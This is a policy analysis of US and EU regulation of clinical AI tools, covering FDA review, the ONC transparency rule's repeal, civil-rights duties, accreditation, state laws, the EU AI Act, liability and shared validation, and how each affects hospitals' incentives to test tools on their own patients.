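The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and reviews many of them before companies may sell them. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) sets out the four tests for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as laboratory results. It must advise a health professional without replacing that person's judgement. The professional must be able to review the basis for the advice, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

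Whether the FDA oversees clinical software often depends on how urgent the decision is. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device it should oversee. Clinicians who must act at once have no time to examine the software's reasoning, and people under time pressure are more likely to follow a machine's advice. CITI Program, a provider of research training, notes that sepsis and stroke alerts therefore count as devices.

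The FDA's 2022 guidance listed sepsis alerts as devices. By then, hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model without FDA clearance, and many went on using it. The law is binding, but the guidance only describes how the FDA interprets it, and developers make the first judgement about whether their own products are exempt. The 2026 version of the guidance relaxed the policy on software that offers a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense. The law firm Covington judges in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that this was not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

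Most ambient scribes remain outside this system. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance does not directly address documentation assistants or medical chatbots. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026 and asked for comments. New rules are therefore probably some way off.

Even when the FDA reviews a tool, it does not require hospitals to test the tool on their own patients. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article by the lawyer Douglas Grimm and the investor Douglas McCormack, reports that the agency had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025. It cites a study in which about 43% of recalls of such devices came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, so review before sale evidently misses some faults.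 In September 2025 the FDA asked how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, and the replies disagreed about scope and method.

### The federal transparency rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal office, certifies EHR software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, vendors that supply a predictive tool with certified software have had to show users 31 facts about it. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay by the commentator Nonalgorithmic, lists them. They include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, and how the developer validated it and will monitor it.

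ONC is about to abolish its AI transparency requirement for certified health IT. Its draft rule would have removed 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes 14 but still cuts AI transparency (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It was published on 28 October, and the requirement ends on 28 December. Certification will also no longer require developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, including by monitoring them for drift, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

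Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's three main reasons for this change: clinicians seldom opened the information while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the change. Some argued that the information was really for the hospital staff who buy and oversee AI. That objection seems right, since a committee deciding whether to switch on an alert needs to know how the developer validated the model, even though a nurse responding to the alert does not. ONC's third reason is also weak for the many tools in EHRs that the FDA does not review.

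There is little evidence that the requirement made hospitals check more. The share of hospitals that evaluated most of their predictive models rose between 2023 and 2024, before the requirement took effect. Removing it will still make checking harder, because hospitals will have to ask for the same facts in their contracts. A chain with dozens of hospitals can insist on them, but a vendor has less reason to negotiate with a small independent hospital.

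A purchaser can also require records of how a tool performs. Medicare does this in WISeR, a pilot in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will cover certain treatments. In its first three months, Medicare officials sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 22 of every 38, which raised the total to 84%. This does not prove that the software was faulty, because its job may have been to pass doubtful cases to a person. Medicare had these records, but the public learned of them only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them.

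### The federal duty on hospitals

A federal rule under the Affordable Care Act applies to nearly every hospital because they receive federal money. Since May 2025 it has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The Office for Civil Rights in the US Department of Health and Human Services enforces the rule, mainly by investigating complaints.

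The rule does not require a hospital to measure a tool's accuracy, and checking only a tool's inputs can miss serious bias. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race, but it used predicted costs as a stand-in for illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* recounts that Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected, and would have made up 46.5% without the bias. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still cover such a tool, but a hospital that searched only for tools with race as an input would not find it.

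### Accreditation and certification

The Joint Commission is a private organisation that accredits most US hospitals. In September 2025 it issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements, including written AI policies, ongoing quality monitoring and bias assessment. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certification for the responsible use of AI, whose five areas include monitoring and validation. Certification is voluntary, and the only penalty for failing is not receiving the certificate.

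The programme is too new for anyone to know whether certified hospitals check their AI tools more than they did before. Many applicants will probably be hospitals that already check thoroughly. Certification could still affect competition, because hospitals can advertise it. But, like published validation results, it would reward good checking only if it depended on what hospitals find. A survey that CPI cites found that 84% of responding health care organisations had an AI governance committee by December 2025, but having a committee does not mean that an organisation tests its tools.

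Medicare accepts the Joint Commission's accreditation as proof that a hospital meets most of Medicare's conditions for payment. If the Joint Commission moved its AI standards from the optional certificate into ordinary accreditation, hospitals would find it very hard to refuse them.

### State laws

States have mostly required hospitals and insurers to disclose their use of AI or to keep a person involved. In California, since January 2025, a health care provider that uses generative AI to send patients clinical information must disclose this unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Another California law, in force since then, allows only licensed clinicians to deny care as medically unnecessary. It is also one of the few state laws that require monitoring, because health insurers must periodically review their AI tools' performance. State health and insurance regulators enforce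 these laws.

Since September 2025, Texas has required clinicians who use AI to help with diagnosis to review the records it creates. A broader law, in effect since January 2026, requires health care providers to tell patients about AI used in their treatment. Neither law requires a hospital to test an AI tool on its own patients.

A law Colorado passed in 2024 would have required deployers of AI in health care, lending, insurance and hiring to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 while businesses pressed for a rewrite, so deployers did not know which requirements to prepare for.

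### Duties on deployers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives deployers duties of their own when they use a high-risk system. High-risk uses include deciding which emergency patients to treat first, judging whether someone qualifies for a loan, and pricing health insurance. A deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor it. A deployer that thinks the system may be dangerous must stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities. Deployers must also report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. National regulators will enforce these duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

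None of these duties applies yet, so there is no evidence of their effect. They were to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical devices.

The Act comes closer than US law to requiring diligence, but mainly while a system is in use. A hospital does not have to validate a system on its own patients unless the developer's instructions require it. If Epic's advice against relying on its sepsis score in a patient's first hour appeared in such instructions, an EU hospital would have to follow it. But developers have a reason to require little in their instructions, because that makes their systems easier to sell.

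The postponement could also encourage early buying. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by a separate deadline. A private hospital or bank might therefore buy a system before the duties begin, as lawyers in Missouri advised hospitals to do with surgical robots.

### Sharing tests and incident reports

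Much of the work of checking a tool is the same at every hospital. Suppose a full validation takes 100 hours, with 80 spent on checking the developer's claims, writing the test software and comparing groups of patients, and 20 on choosing an alert threshold from the hospital's own records. Ten hospitals that shared the common work would need 28 hours each (8 plus 20), and a hundred would need just under 21 each. Every hospital would still need the 20 local hours, because the right threshold differs between hospitals.

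Pooling also produces evidence that no small hospital could collect alone. Mass General Brigham had 36 sepsis cases among multiracial and other patients. Ten similar groups would together have about 360, which would make an estimate of the model's accuracy for those patients roughly three times as precise.

The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which collects the results of imaging AI from participating sites and compares them with radiologists' reports. This comparison makes monitoring cheap, but it would not catch an error that the radiologist and the software both made. In 2024, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a national network of independent testing laboratories. Critics, including members of Congress, objected that large health systems and technology companies would be judging products that competed with their own.

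A common test set for all developers' models costs even less. In a 2019 sepsis competition run by PhysioNet, an archive of medical data, the organisers gave teams records from two hospital systems, then tested their models on hidden records from those two and a third. The winning model did well on the first two but scored below zero on the third, which means it would have been worse than raising no alerts at all. A model that does well on a shared test therefore still needs to be tested locally.

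Sharing a check can also spread a single mistake. Suppose ten hospitals use a tool with a serious fault, and any one check has a 20% chance of missing it. If the hospitals check independently, two of them on average will miss the fault, but at least one will almost certainly find it. If they all rely on one shared check, the average is still two, but there is an 80% chance that none of them miss the fault and a 20% chance that all ten do. Separate checks are therefore better if a hospital that finds the fault warns the others.

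A shared validation service can pass the same error to every member. Epic, for example, originally identified sepsis cases by the treatment patients received, and a shared service that had copied this definition would have overstated the accuracy of Epic's model. Members could reduce this risk by having two or three hospitals repeat each shared test with their own methods, which would cost far less than ten full validations.

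Hospitals can also share reports of AI failures. In August 2026, ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, extended its error-reporting network to cover AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can report errors confidentially to patient safety organisations such as ECRI, and lawyers generally cannot use those reports in court. This removes one reason not to report errors, but it also keeps a hospital's competitors and patients from learning which hospital had the problem. The network is also better at finding visible faults, such as a diagnosis invented by an AI scribe, than less visible ones, such as a sepsis alert that never sounded. Nobody has yet published evidence of what the AI reports have achieved.

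### Who pays when an untested tool harms a patient

In the US, the patient often bears the loss. To win a malpractice claim, a patient must usually prove that a clinician or hospital fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the injury. CPI describes the law on AI as unsettled. Clinicians remain responsible for their decisions even if they relied on the software in good faith. A developer can often argue that it had a duty to warn the doctor, not the patient. A hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own carelessness in choosing or maintaining equipment.

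A patient harmed by an untested sepsis model has a difficult legal case. If the model raised no alert, the hospital can argue that doctors should have recognised sepsis anyway. The patient's lawyer then has to find out which version was running and show that a local test would have exposed the fault. Contracts may also require the hospital to pay. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described clauses in which health software vendors made hospitals responsible for errors, even software errors the vendor had been told about.

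Competition could lower the legal standard of care. Courts judge a hospital partly by what other hospitals do, so if most launch a tool untested, skipping the test starts to look normal. Judges can still find a hospital negligent for following common practice. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be slow to take a sensible precaution. But the same reasoning could help a patient who sues a hospital for lacking an AI tool that others had adopted, which would give hospitals a reason to adopt such tools quickly.

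In the example of two hospitals deciding whether to validate an AI system, each will validate only if it bears more than half of the harm to patients. Liability would have to be much stronger for hospitals to bear that much. In a study of New York hospitals in 1984, under 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. If 2% of patients harmed by AI filed a claim and all won, the average payment would have to exceed 25 times the harm for the hospital to bear more than half of the total.

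Insurance can strengthen or weaken a deployer's incentive to check its AI tools. If a hospital pays the same premium however little it checks, insurance weakens the incentive by reducing what the hospital loses when a tool fails. An insurer that asked for validation records and charged more without them would strengthen it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. Under such an exclusion the deployer has to pay for harm the AI causes, but a small deployer may be unable to, and then the injured person gets nothing.

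The EU is making it easier to sue developers. Its new product liability rules, for products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. This should encourage developers to test, but it does less to encourage hospitals, whose own liability still depends on each country's law.

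### Do these duties favour the largest organisations?

Grimm and McCormack argue in the CPI article that regulation is concentrating the market for medical AI. They cite estimates that a new digital health company needs $75,000 to $250,000 for basic regulatory and security work, and over $500,000 if it needs FDA clearance. Hospitals prefer vendors that look likely to keep up with the rules, and many find it easiest to take AI from their EHR company. Fixed costs are also a heavier burden for a small hospital than for a chain. ONC makes a related argument for its cuts, which it expects to bring more competitors into the market for certified software.

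The cost figures are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow for every duty. Vendors had a strong position long before most of these rules existed, because hospitals keep their records in the vendors' software. Removing a duty from developers can also move the work to hospitals. ONC's change may help a small software company that no longer has to prepare 31 facts, but hurt a small hospital that must now obtain them itself. Small deployers often pay less when the duty falls on the developer, who can do the work once for all its customers.

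Grimm and McCormack mention that specialist firms may sell compliance help to small developers, though they doubt it will come quickly enough. Small hospitals could get similar help from shared validation. Regulators could also scale duties to risk, so that a clinic using a scheduling tool has less to do than a hospital using a sepsis alert.

### Effects on the incentive to check

In the two-hospital example, a measure can raise h (a hospital's own loss from a faulty launch), lower s (the business it loses by validating while a rival launches) or lower c (the cost of validation).

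| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Checking required of deployers | Enforced by | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FDA device review** | Binding on developers | None on their own patients | FDA | Lowers c, by producing evidence |
| **ONC transparency rule** | Binding on developers until 28 December | None | ONC's certification programme | Its removal raises c |
| **Federal discrimination rule** | Binding on hospitals | Finding tools that use race, sex and similar inputs | Office for Civil Rights | Raises h |
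| **Joint Commission certification** | Voluntary | Monitoring and validation | Joint Commission | May lower s |
| **California and Texas laws** | Binding | Mostly disclosure and human review | State agencies | Raises h slightly |
| **EU duties on deployers** | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Oversight, monitoring, incident reports | National regulators | Will raise h |
| **Shared tests and error reports** | Voluntary | Whatever members agree | Nobody | Lowers c |
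| **Liability** | Binding but unsettled | None specified in advance | Courts | Raises h |

Only the Joint Commission's certificate might directly lower s, and only if patients or doctors come to care about it. None of these measures makes a hospital wait until its rival has also validated, and none withholds the income from launching first, the way Medicare's trial requirement did for lung surgery. No binding US rule here requires a hospital to test a tool on its own patients before relying on it, and ambient scribes usually lack even the evidence that FDA review would produce.
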